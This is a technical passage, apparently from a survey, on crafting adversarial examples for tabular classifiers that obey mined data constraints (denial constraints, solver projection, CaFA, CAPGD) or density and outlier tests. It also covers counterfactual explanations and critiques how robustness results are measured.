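An exact rule carries less risk. No pair of rows breaks it, so all the other rows in the table still pass whichever row takes the place of x′. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, rely on this when they explain a classifier's decision by looking for small changes that would reverse it. They assume that the table satisfies all the rules and require that it still does after the changed row is added, which amounts to holding each existing row fixed in turn and checking the changed row against it.

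The resulting rules can still be too strict for rows outside the table. Under one rule for New York housing, a property with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type must have at least as much floor space. The data include a Brooklyn condo with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 704 square feet. Given this row, no condo with one bedroom and one bathroom may exceed 704 square feet. The rule therefore rejects an altered condo of 1,750 square feet, although a one-bedroom condo of that size is unusual but possible.

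Fixing every row also takes a lot of computation. Asael and colleagues obtained more than seven million single-row rules for one census dataset. For the bank data, 5,000 denial constraints and about 39,000 training rows would give nearly 200 million.

### Ranking the rules and the fixed rows

Ben-Tov and colleagues keep the number manageable by selecting both the denial constraints and the rows to fix. They take the 10,000 shortest rules that FastADC finds and score each with a weighted sum of four measures, using a sample of 3,000 training rows. They chose the weights by looking at the rankings that different values produced.

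Chu and colleagues define a rule's succinctness as the length of the shortest possible rule divided by the rule's own length. They measure length by the number of different symbols, counting rows, features, operators and constants. The rule that `previous` determines the outcome uses two rows, two features and two operators, for a total of six symbols. The shortest possible rule has four, so this one scores 4/6, or 0.67.

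Coverage, also from Chu and colleagues, measures how close the pairs come to breaking the rule. A pair that obeys a rule with m conditions and satisfies k of them gets a weight of (k + 1)/m, and coverage is the average weight. Two clients with the same previous and the same outcome support the rule more than two clients who differ in previous and share an outcome, because the first pair satisfies one condition and the second satisfies none. In the 100-row table, every pair that obeys the rule satisfies exactly one of its two conditions, so coverage is 1, the highest possible score.

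One of the other two measures is the share of pairs that violate the rule, and the other is the share of rows that belong to at least one such pair. The two can differ greatly. In the 100-row table, only 0.5% of pairs break the rule, but all ten contacted clients belong to such a pair, so the share of rows is 10%. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe their 1% tolerance as a share of pairs in one place and a share of rows in another. If the limit applied to rows, the miner would reject this rule. Martin and colleagues describe the usual definition as a share of pairs.

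Succinctness and coverage do little to filter out false rules. A rule with only one condition is among the shortest, and every pair that obeys it gets full weight in the coverage score. Martin and colleagues calculated that "no two people share a zip code" has a succinctness of 1 and a coverage of 0.99996. The false rule about state and gender also had fairly high coverage, at 0.75.

Ben-Tov and colleagues choose the fixed rows by ranking them by how many other rows comply with the resulting rule. For the 100 clients, this favors an x′ with previous = 0, because all 100 rows then comply, whereas only 95 do if x′ is a success. Most of their experiments used the top 5,000 denial constraints with one fixed row each. When they used 7,000 constraints with 500 fixed rows each, the set rejected most of the real bank rows they tested.

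But ranking by compliance also favours rules that almost never apply. Suppose the table gains one client with previous = 7 and a failed outcome. That row yields the rule that any client with previous = 7 must have a failed outcome. Every row complies, because no other client has that value. If one of the 90 uncontacted clients also had a mistaken outcome, this nearly useless rule would rank above the useful rule about uncontacted clients, which would then have one exception. A ranking that also counted the rows each rule applies to would avoid this.

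### Comparing each feature only with itself

Ben-Tov and colleagues also restrict the conditions to comparisons of the same feature in both rows, such as salary with salary, mainly because FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions. They add that comparing different features is mostly irrelevant because the features mean different things. However, one of the rules they wrote by hand for the phishing data does compare different features, since it requires a web address to contain fewer digits than characters.

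A rule can still link several features, because each of its conditions may concern a different one. Take the table in which total income equals salary plus bonus. Denial constraints cannot add, but this one is true of every pair:

not (x.salary ≥ x′.salary and x.bonus ≥ x′.bonus and x.total < x′.total).

If x′ has salary 45, bonus 18 and total 63, then any row with at least that salary and bonus must have a total of at least 63. This rule rejects the impossible row with salary 50, bonus 20 and total 60. Denial constraints use the original numbers, so they avoid the binning that can make Valiant's clauses miss this error.

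The result still depends on the fixed row. The same impossible row would pass if x′ had salary 20, bonus 5 and total 25, because 60 is above 25. Even with the better choice of x′, a total of 65 would pass, although the correct total is 70. Many fixed rows together would approximate the sum closely, but a single one excludes only totals that are too low compared with its own. Every real row complies with both versions of the rule, so ranking by compliance doesn't favor the more useful one.

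## Making adversarial examples obey mined rules

After a program mines a set of rules, an attack still has to find a row that satisfies them and fools the classifier. These aims often conflict, because the change that fools the classifier may also break a rule. An attack can penalize broken rules during the search or enforce the rules after every step. It can also ignore the rules until the search ends and then project the row onto L, which means changing the row as little as possible to satisfy them.

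Most of these attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. The gradient of the loss shows, for each feature, whether raising or lowering it makes the prediction worse. PGD moves every feature a small step in the worse direction and repeats:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" brings the row back within the budget. The "projection" in PGD's name refers to this clipping and has nothing to do with rules about the data.

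### A penalty during the search

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) turns each rule into a penalty. The penalty is zero if the row satisfies the rule and otherwise measures how far the row is from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b, or zero if that is negative |
| a = b | the size of the difference between a and b |
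| A and B | the penalty of A plus the penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

C-PGD takes the same steps as PGD but maximises the loss minus the sum of the penalties. Its rules were written by hand, but the translation also works for mined ones. In the salary example, if we fix one row at salary 45, bonus 18 and total 63, the denial constraint becomes "salary is below 45, or bonus is below 18, or total is at least 63". The impossible row with salary 50, bonus 20 and total 60 misses these conditions by 5, 2 and 3, so its penalty is the smallest of these, 2. The nearest way to satisfy the rule is to lower the bonus. At a bonus of 17.9 the penalty is zero, but the row is still impossible because its total is 60 when it should be 67.9.

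A penalty doesn't guarantee that a row obeys the rules, since the search can settle where the gain in loss outweighs the penalty for breaking one. The penalty for an "or" rule is the smaller of two penalties, which is usually not a convex function, so a search that follows its gradient can get stuck. C-PGD leaves non-convex penalties out of the gradient and handles those rules with a repair function. Every denial constraint with two or more conditions becomes an "or" rule, so C-PGD is poorly suited to these constraints.

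Even with hand-written rules, C-PGD had limited success. On loan applications, one rule required the monthly instalment to match the amount, interest rate and term. C-PGD found rows that satisfied all the rules for 61.7% of applicants and rows that fooled the neural network for 22.0%. Its feasible success rate, the share of attacked rows that both fooled the network and satisfied all the rules, was only 9.85%, compared with zero for plain PGD.

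Simonetto and colleagues also built MoEvA2, which uses the same penalties without gradients. It makes many copies of the original row, mutates and recombines them, and keeps the best based on the classifier's output, the distance from the original and the total penalty. It reached 97.5% on the loan data. It is slow because it has to run the classifier on many generations of candidates.

### Enforcing the rules at every step

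An attack could instead correct the row after each step so that it stays near L. Sheatsley and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments with their mined clauses and found that the rules sometimes confined the search to small "archipelagos" around the original row.

The protocol example shows how this can happen if the network carries no DNS traffic. To get from TCP-SSH to UDP-NTP, an attack that changes one feature at a time must pass through UDP-SSH or TCP-NTP, both of which are impossible. If it must obey the rules at every step, it can never leave TCP-SSH. An attack that may break a rule temporarily can reach UDP-NTP.

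In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) combined a penalty with a repair at every step. Their attack, CAPGD, looks for rules that give one feature as a formula of others and recalculates that feature. If a step changes the salary, for example, the repair sets the total to salary plus bonus. One neural network for detecting phishing addresses kept an accuracy of 92.8% under C-PGD but only 12.6% under CAPGD. This difference cannot be attributed to the repair alone, because CAPGD also adapts its step size, carries momentum from one step to the next and makes a second attempt from a random starting point. An earlier version of the paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), describes a search with penalties, followed by a check of every rule and then a repair.

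This kind of repair needs formulas, and the rules in these experiments were again hand-written. The denial constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined contain only comparisons, so CAPGD cannot use them to recalculate features.

In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) present TCGE, an algorithm that plugs into existing attacks and applies the largest change that breaks no rule. They report that in four domains it produced valid adversarial examples with little extra running time. TCGE handles linear and nonlinear rules, correlated features and relational constraints. They mention no step in the abstract for mining these constraints from data, so the tester apparently has to supply them.

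### Projecting the finished row

Both attacks that researchers designed around mined rules, by Sheatsley and colleagues and by Ben-Tov and colleagues, leave the relation constraints until the end. Their projections follow the same steps:

1. Check the altered row against every rule. If it breaks none, leave it alone.
2. For each feature, count the rules that its current value satisfies by itself.
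3. Free the features with the lowest counts and hold the rest fixed.
4. Ask a solver to fill in the freed features so that every rule holds.
5. Run the classifier on the result, which counts as a success only if the classifier still gets it wrong.

For the bank client with no earlier contacts, an attack that changes the outcome from "unknown" to "success" breaks a rule. If the program lets the solver change only the outcome, the solver has to restore "unknown", which undoes the attack. If the program lets it change the number of contacts instead, the solver can satisfy the rule by changing 0 to 1. The attack still works if the classifier misclassifies the repaired row.

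The counts in step 2 help because a value that satisfies many rules may be the only one satisfying some of them, so changing it could break more rules than it fixes. Sheatsley and colleagues call the features with low counts the most constrained, while Ben-Tov and colleagues call them the least constrained, but both free the same features.

Sheatsley and colleagues use the DPLL (Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland) solver. It tries a value for one undecided condition and works out what follows. If all but one of a clause's conditions have failed, for example, the last one must hold. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it backtracks. It may change at most 20% of the features, or two of the ten in the phishing data. When the program moves a continuous feature to a new bin, it sets the feature to the edge of that bin nearest the old value.

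CaFA, the attack system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, uses Z3, a solver that also handles numbers and inequalities, so it can work with denial constraints directly. CaFA adds the structure constraints and a limit on how far the projection may move each value. It frees up to half the features for Z3 to change and finds the smallest sufficient number by binary search. Binary search works here because Z3 can leave a freed feature unchanged, so freeing one more never removes a solution.

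Projection can be slow even with a good solver. Asael and colleagues proved that deciding whether any row satisfies a set of denial constraints is NP-hard, even if every rule concerns a single row. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether yes/no values can satisfy a list of three-part "or" statements. They turn each statement into a rule that forbids the one combination of values making it false, so "A or B or not C" becomes "not (A = no and B = no and C = yes)". A fast method for finding a valid row would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

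### Why changing few features helps

The original row usually satisfies the rules, and an attack can break a rule only by changing one of the features in it. An attack that changes fewer features therefore tends to leave more rules untouched. For example, suppose each rule links two features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and changing two features leaves 28 of those pairs untouched, while changing six leaves only 6. The smaller attack also leaves less to repair, which helps when the solver may change only a few features.

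PGD, by contrast, moves every feature with a nonzero gradient at every step, however little that feature contributes to the misclassification. Sheatsley and colleagues could not project about 40% of the phishing rows PGD produced, and suspected that PGD was changing too many features.

### Constrained Saliency Projection

Their alternative, Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), changes one feature per step. It first calculates how much a small increase in each feature would raise or lower the classifier's score for each class. Suppose the attack wants the class t. For feature i, let a be the effect on the score of t and b the combined effect on the scores of all the other classes. The feature's saliency is

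Sᵢ = 0 if a and b have the same sign, and a · |b| otherwise.

CSP picks the feature whose saliency Sᵢ is largest in absolute value, then raises it if Sᵢ is positive and lowers it if Sᵢ is negative. If feature 1 has a = 0.4 and b = −0.3, its saliency is 0.12. If feature 2 has a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, its saliency is −0.25, so CSP lowers feature 2, which raises the score of t and lowers the others. A feature with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 gets zero, because raising it would also help the other classes. To cause any mistake rather than a specific one, CSP uses the row's correct class as t and reverses the signs of the effects.

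Sheatsley and colleagues scale continuous features to run from 0 to 1 and change them by 0.01 per step, while categorical features switch directly from one value to another. The program also keeps each feature within the range observed in the data for the row's class, which is meant to ensure that a network attack still behaves like an attack after the changes. When the search ends, DPLL projects the row onto the set of rows that obey the mined rules.

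After ten steps, at most 10% of CSP's rows broke the mined clauses, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's. DPLL could project almost all of CSP's rows. The comparison somewhat favors CSP, because ten CSP steps make only ten changes, while ten PGD steps can change every feature ten times.

### TabPGD and feature-count reduction

CaFA's own search, TabPGD, adapts each step of PGD to the type of feature. It changes continuous features in steps proportional to each feature's range, and does the same for whole numbers before rounding them. A category cannot change by a small amount, so TabPGD adds up the gradients for each possible category over all steps and switches to the one with the largest sum. It then clips every value to its permitted range and to the perturbation budget, and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake or after 100 steps. With a budget of one thirtieth of each feature's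 range, a bank client's age can change by at most two years and the balance by about 3,670.

A second procedure, CWL0, reduces the number of changed features. It adapts an image attack by Carlini and Wagner, and the "L0" stands for the number of values that change. After each run of TabPGD, it scores every feature:

pᵢ = gᵢ · δᵢ / Rᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss, δᵢ the change to the feature and Rᵢ the feature's range. The product gᵢ · δᵢ estimates how much that change raised the loss. CWL0 freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again, for up to 30 rounds or until it can make no further progress. It adds up the scores of all the entries in a one-hot encoding, so a category counts as one feature.

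On the phishing data, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful rows differed from the originals in 5.5 features on average with TabPGD alone and 2.1 after CWL0. The share of rows that satisfied the mined denial constraints before any projection was 0.3% with plain PGD, 19.4% with TabPGD alone, and 49.6% after CWL0.

### Do the rules protect a classifier?

Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of PGD's adversarial examples broke the rules they had mined. On the phishing data, projecting the invalid rows to satisfy the rules restored as much as 34% of the classifier's accuracy. They concluded that domains with constraints are naturally more robust than those without, such as images.

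That conclusion depends on their counting rows that DPLL failed to repair as correctly classified, although the classifier had not resisted anything. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' summary of the phishing results, 60% of the PGD rows satisfied the rules after projection, and 60% both satisfied them and fooled the classifier. If so, every row that DPLL repaired still worked as an attack, and all the remaining accuracy came from failed repairs. For CSP, the corresponding figures are 100% and 60%, so the classifier got 40% of the repaired rows right.

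Ben-Tov and colleagues then attacked a phishing classifier under the same kind of rules. Using TabPGD with CWL0, CaFA reached a feasible success rate of 87.6%, compared with the 60% reported earlier. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Sheatsley and colleagues attacked a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, while Ben-Tov and colleagues used five layers of 128. CaFA could also free half the features instead of a fifth, and its published algorithm does not restrict features to the ranges of the row's own class.

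A fairer comparison comes from the attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues ran themselves.

| Attack on the phishing classifier | Feasible success under Valiant's clauses |
|---|---|
| PGD as in Sheatsley and colleagues, re-implemented | 32.4% |
| PGD with tuned settings | 67.1% |
| TabPGD | 82.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 87.6% |

A tester who used only the weakest of these attacks would report that the classifier withstood 68% of attempts, while one who used the strongest would report 12%. The re-implementation may be weaker than the original, whose code was not public, but tuning alone doubled PGD's success rate. CaFA also succeeded in 87.8% of attempts on the bank data and 83.2% on the adult data (census records used to predict income), compared with 26.9% and 51.2% for PGD.

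Adding rules can never help an attacker who already searches perfectly, because rules only remove options. The protection they give is therefore the difference in success between a perfect search without the rules and a perfect search with them. Experiments use imperfect attacks, so they can overstate this protection. If an attack breaks many rules unnecessarily, its success collapses when the rules apply, and the classifier looks robust. On the phishing data, TabPGD fooled the classifier on 99.8% of rows when it had to obey only structure constraints. CaFA fooled it on 87.6% under the clauses, so the clauses protected at most about 12% of the rows. These clauses are permissive, and a stricter set could protect more.

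Experiments with hand-written rules show the same pattern. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues paired PGD with a solver on records of botnet traffic. Every repaired row satisfied the rules, but none fooled the neural network, while MoEvA2 fooled it on every row. In 2024 tests by Simonetto and colleagues, the network TabNet kept 96.1% accuracy on botnet traffic under CAPGD, but MoEvA2 reduced it to zero. Not every high score is misleading, though, as two other networks still resisted after a tenfold increase in search rounds.

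The choice of attack is still unsettled for tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to handle many different tables. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests them with CAPGD and with CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the rows where CAPGD fails. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a simpler method that trains a small network to imitate the model, runs a version of PGD against the imitation, and tries the resulting rows on the real model. This method clips each feature to its observed range but does not fully repair violations of relation constraints, so it may count impossible rows as successes. It may also miss possible rows that would fool the real model, because it searches against an imitation.

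### Success rates under denial constraints

Denial constraints are harder to satisfy than the permissive clauses. Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked multilayer perceptrons on three datasets, using their standard set of 5,000 rules, and averaged the results over three runs of 1,000 test rows.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| PGD, then projection | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
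| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD | 19.3% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| TabPGD, then projection | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then projection | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

All the figures are feasible success rates, and C-PGD and MoEvA2 included the mined rules in their penalties. Projection helped TabPGD far more than it helped PGD. On the phishing data, projection with the same solver and rules raised TabPGD's rate from 19.3% to 67.0%, but PGD's rate reached only 2.3% because 6.5% of its rows satisfied the rules even after projection.

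CWL0 clearly raised success before projection, but after projection it made almost no difference on two datasets and lowered success on the third. More of its phishing rows satisfied the rules (93.3% against 88.5%), but fewer continued to fool the classifier (63.5% against 78.5%). An attack that depends on two features is presumably easy to undo when the solver has to change one of them. CWL0's remaining advantage is that its successful phishing rows had about three changed features after projection instead of five or six.

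On the bank data, 56.7% of TabPGD's rows satisfied the rules after projection, and the solver found no solution for the other 43% within its limits. Only half of the rows that satisfied the rules still fooled the classifier, for an overall success rate of 28.4%. The classifier is not necessarily safe on the remaining 71.6%, because a different search might have succeeded on some of them. The success rate may also include mistakes that no attack caused, because the published formula divides by all test rows, including the 11% that the classifier already gets wrong.

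CaFA also outperformed MoEvA2 on TabNet. Its combination of TabPGD, CWL0 and projection reached 44.1% on phishing, 17.6% on bank and 43.7% on adult, compared with 37.3%, 12.6% and 30.7% for MoEvA2. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test CAPGD, so their results show only that projection beat the older penalty attacks.

### The same machinery for explaining decisions

Finding a counterfactual explanation, such as "the loan would have gone through with a higher income", is much like finding an adversarial example, but the aim is to inform, and several different answers are better than one. Asael and colleagues use DiCE, a program that proposes varied small changes, and then use Z3 to project each proposal onto a set of denial constraints. They mined most of the constraints with FastADC and added hand-written ones for two of their four datasets.

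Unlike CaFA, their method searches again from the projected point if projection undoes the change in prediction. For example, DiCE enlarged a Manhattan condo from 679 to 1,750 square feet to push its predicted price above a million dollars. Projection cut the area to 704 square feet, the most the rule on floor space allows, and the prediction fell back below a million. The method then ran DiCE again from the 704-square-foot condo and eventually found a valid answer with three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet. An attack could use the same loop for rows that stop fooling the classifier after projection.

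Between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's own proposals broke at least one rule, depending on the dataset. None of Asael and colleagues' results did, but the solver guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the rules are right. On two datasets, obeying the rules moved the results less than 10% further from the original row. On census data it moved them about 31% further, and on New York housing the results were closer, because DiCE had moved too far, into impossible rows. These averages come from only ten rows per dataset, with ten runs each.

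Asael and colleagues had to make the solver much faster because they hold every row in the table fixed in turn. One method builds the rules once and reuses them, since they do not depend on the row being projected. The other drops rules that cannot affect the result. For example, if the property type must stay "condo", a rule comparing properties of the same type can ignore all the houses. On the census data, dropping rules left 246,000 of the more than seven million single-row rules. Generating the explanations took 18,871 seconds without either method, 301 with the first and 334 with the second.

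## Density estimates and outlier tests as limits on an attack

A density estimate or outlier test replaces thousands of rules with one score per row, which measures how typical the row is of the data. L contains the rows whose scores pass a threshold. The score can capture loose tendencies that no logical rule describes, such as income rising with age. But the data don't determine where to set the threshold.

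### Choosing the threshold

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the usual approach of accepting the densest region that holds a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. L then rejects 5% of valid rows by design, or about 2,260 clients in the bank-marketing table. The roughly 90 students who are married or over 35 make up only 0.2% of the table, so L could reject all of them. A threshold that keeps 99.9% of rows would reject only about 45, but L would have to expand to include the most isolated clients and would therefore accept more impossible rows.

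Some thresholds are much stricter. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) uses the median density of the training rows, so about half of those rows fail. That may suit advice to a loan applicant, who is better served by a typical example than a rare one, but a security test with this threshold would miss any attack that uses a slightly unusual row.

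The threshold can enter an attack as a filter, which discards unacceptable rows after the search, or as a penalty during it. With a typicality score s(x) and a threshold τ, a penalised search maximises

loss(x) − λ · max(0, τ − s(x)),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty disappears once the row passes the test. A filter works with any detector but, like checking mined rules only at the end, it can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

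### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score measures how far a row is from the average row, taking into account how the features vary together:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ holds the mean of each feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes

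d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19,

where a and b are the two values measured from their means.

Suppose an attack starts from the average row. The moves (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same ordinary length, 1.41. The first raises both features, which tend to rise together in real rows, and its squared distance is 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. The second raises one feature and lowers the other, and its squared distance is 3.8/0.19 = 20. If the data follow a normal distribution, 95% of rows have a squared distance below 5.99, so the test accepts the first move and rejects the second. The attack could change both features by up to 2.39 in the same direction, but only by 0.55 in opposite directions.

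The 5.99 cutoff comes from the chi-square distribution and assumes the data are normally distributed. For other distributions, as many as a third of real rows can lie beyond it. A tester can avoid the assumption by using the 95th percentile of the distances in the data as the cutoff.

Categorical features cause more trouble. The entries of a one-hot encoding always add up to 1, so Σ has no inverse unless the tester drops one of them. Rare categories also look like outliers. If a category covers 1% of rows, its column alone makes the squared distance of each of those rows at least 99. The 95% cutoff for 20 columns is 31.4, so the test rejects every row in the category.

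### Limiting the move instead of the row

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) applies the same distance to the change δ. It requires δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε², so the permitted changes form an ellipsoid stretched along the correlations in the data. If a PGD step takes δ outside the ellipsoid, the method shrinks δ until it fits. With ε² = 5.99, it would leave (1, 1) unchanged and shorten (1, −1) to (0.55, −0.55).

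Limiting the size of a move does not guarantee that the resulting row is typical of the data. A row at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4.21 from the mean and passes the 95% test. The move (1, 1) has a squared size of only 1.05 by the same measure, but it takes the row to (3, 3), where the squared distance from the mean is 9.47 and the row fails the test. A theorem by Erdemir and colleagues links small distances to realistic rows for Gaussian data, but the quantity it uses depends only on the move δ, not on where the row ends up.

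They used the ellipsoid mainly for adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on changes of about the same average length that did not account for the correlations. In one test, the attack edited real PDF malware, so every altered row corresponded to an actual file. The normally trained classifier caught 11.1% of the altered files, the comparison classifier caught 87.4%, and the one trained with the ellipsoid caught 92.9%. In a test on Twitter spam, with training changes of average length 1, training with the ellipsoid raised the share of examples caught from 53.2% to 88.8% against DeepFool, an attack that does not account for correlations.

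These results suggest that the ellipsoid is a better guide to the changes a classifier should withstand. They are only indirect evidence about feasibility, because the experiments measured what the classifiers caught and did not test whether the training rows were possible. Erdemir and colleagues also dropped the unordered categorical features from the credit data, which left 12 of the 20 features.

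The choice of region can also change a robustness score even if the classifier stays the same. For one spam classifier, a program could prove that no attack within a plain ball would succeed for 34.7% of 1,000 spammers, compared with 80.2% for attacks within the ellipsoid. The higher figure is reassuring only if real spammers preserve the correlations between features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a theoretical reason for such gaps. It analyzes a Gaussian model and attributes a classifier's vulnerability to the mismatch between ordinary distance and Mahalanobis distance.

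### Local outlier factor and isolation forest

Mahalanobis distance treats the data as one cloud. If the rows form two separate clusters, the average row may lie in the empty space between them and still get a perfect score of zero. The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing a row with its neighbours. In the simplest version, the program measures the gap between the new row and the nearest real row, x*, then divides it by the gap between x* and its own nearest neighbour. If the first gap is smaller than the second, the program uses the second gap for both, so the score does not fall below about 1.

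With a single neighbour, the local outlier factor (LOF) gives a new row at a distance of 5 a score of 5 where real rows are 1 apart, and a score of 1 where they are 10 apart. The full version averages over k neighbours. LOF needs only a distance, so it can handle mixed columns if the tester decides how far apart two categories are, for example by counting any change of category as 1. The score then depends on that decision. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024) point out in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* that it also depends on the size of the table. More rows usually mean smaller gaps, so an isolated row may score higher in a larger sample.

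Each tree in an isolation forest repeatedly splits the data on a random feature at a random cut-off value until every row is alone. A row that takes few cuts to separate counts as an outlier. The forest can take categories encoded as numbers or as 0/1 columns. Because each cut uses a single feature, a row with an extreme value separates quickly, but a row with ordinary values in an impossible combination may take many cuts. The score changes in jumps and has no gradient for a search to follow, so it is better suited to filtering rows or comparing attacks than to guiding an attack.

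### Estimating the density itself

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump on every real row and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / hᴰ.

In the kernel density estimate, N is the number of rows, D is the number of features, K is the shape of the bump placed on each row, and h is the bump's width. A Gaussian mixture uses a few large bumps instead, and the tester has to choose how many. Němeček and colleagues write that neither method handles categories well, and Wielopolski and colleagues write that both are hard to apply to tables with many features.

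A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns random numbers z from a known distribution into rows, through steps that it can also run backwards. To score a row, the program runs it back to its z and corrects for how much the network stretched the space around it:

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det(∂x/∂z)|.

If the network doubles a number, x = 2z, it spreads the same probability over twice the width, so the density halves. A real flow chains many steps that are more complicated than doubling. Its density has a gradient that an attack can follow directly. The formula assumes continuous features, and Wielopolski and colleagues tested their flow only on numerical tables.

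Sum-product networks, which Němeček and colleagues use, accept categories directly. They split the rows into groups, multiply the probabilities of separate features within a group, and add up the groups. The 100 bank clients would need two groups. One, with weight 0.9, has no earlier contacts and an unknown outcome. The other, with weight 0.1, has one earlier contact and is split evenly between success and failure. A client with no contacts and a success then has the probability

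0.9 × 1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 × 0.5 = 0,

so any positive threshold rejects this impossible row. A successful client with one contact gets 0.05. Networks learned from larger tables won't separate the groups so neatly, and any dependency within a group is lost.

To use the network in an exact solver, Němeček and colleagues replace each sum with its largest term. This can only lower the estimated probability, so a row that passes the threshold would also pass with the true sum. With two groups, the estimate can be as low as half the true value, so some rows whose true value is just above the threshold fail.

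### Searches that use density

Most of this work is on counterfactual explanations. *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) minimises the Mahalanobis distance between the original row and the new one, plus a multiple of the new row's LOF score. The sum therefore depends on both the change and the resulting row, and would penalise the step from (2, 2) to (3, 3).

The exact cost was too slow to minimise, so DACE replaces the squared Mahalanobis distance with a sum of absolute values and uses only the nearest neighbour for LOF. The solver must still find which of the N reference rows is nearest, and DACE encodes this as N² constraints. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, 2025) reduces these to 2N by adding a variable for the smallest distance. For the whole bank table, that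 would cut two billion constraints to about 90,000.

With 20 reference rows, their version cut solving times by 40% to 78% on two credit datasets. The longest solving time, for a random forest on home-equity loans, fell from 1,115 seconds to 243. The answers had average LOF scores close to 1, between 0.97 and 1.12, but each average comes from only ten rejected applicants. Twenty reference rows are very few for learning what is possible in a table of thousands, and the longer timing tests used at most 200.

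Earlier comparisons had found DACE hard to scale. *FOCUS* (2019) could not run it in some settings, and *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that DACE found answers for only part of the test set. In a robustness test, each missing answer would look like a successful defence.

*FACE* (2019) uses only real rows. It links rows that are close together, gives links through sparse regions more weight, and looks for the path with the lowest total weight to a row that has the desired prediction and passes a density threshold. The result is therefore valid if the data are clean, but it is of little use to an attacker because the classifier may be right about that row. One implementation also needs memory proportional to the square of the number of rows, according to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which used only a sample.

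Later methods relax FACE's requirements on the path. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) compares a strict version, in which every point between two steps must be dense enough, with one that requires this only on average. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood along the path, using a directed graph of the features as its density model. People who have to change their circumstances gradually may need a plausible path, but a path requirement makes L too strict for most attacks because an attacker who can submit the final row straight away doesn't need one.

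Wielopolski and colleagues' method, PPCEF, uses the density of a flow as a penalty and follows its gradient. They compared it with several others, including one that recombines known cases (CBCE), one guided by class prototypes (CEGP), one that checks rows with an autoencoder (CEM), and a plain search with no plausibility term. The results below are averages for a logistic regression on the home-equity loans. Total change is the sum of the changes to all features, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.

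| Method | Share above median density | Isolation forest (below 0 = outlier) | LOF (near 1 = ordinary) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 100% | 0.07 | 65 million | 0.90 |
| CBCE | 54% | 0.07 | 1.10 | 2.84 |
| CEGP | 29% | 0.04 | 35 million | 0.26 |
| CEM | 7% | 0.02 | 250 million | 0.35 |
| Plain search | 0% | 0.03 | 265 million | 0.74 |

PPCEF's 100% is weak evidence of realism, because the method optimises the same kind of score that the test applies. The other two tests give results that differ from that test's and from each other's. On average, the isolation forest rates every method's rows as normal, even those of the plain search, while LOF rates all but CBCE's as extreme outliers. Wielopolski and colleagues do not explain the very high LOF values. Duplicate rows may be the cause, since LOF divides by the distance between rows, which is zero for duplicates, and a few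 such cases would be enough to inflate the average. Whatever the cause, a tester who filtered these rows would reach opposite conclusions depending on the detector.

Requiring typical rows also tends to make the changes larger. PPCEF changed the loan applications more than three times as much as CEGP did. In Němeček and colleagues' example from German credit data, FACE and two methods based on autoencoders suggested shortening a loan by a year or more, and each changed at least five features. An attack with a tight budget may therefore find no row that satisfies both the budget and a high density threshold, although less typical rows would fool the classifier and are possible.

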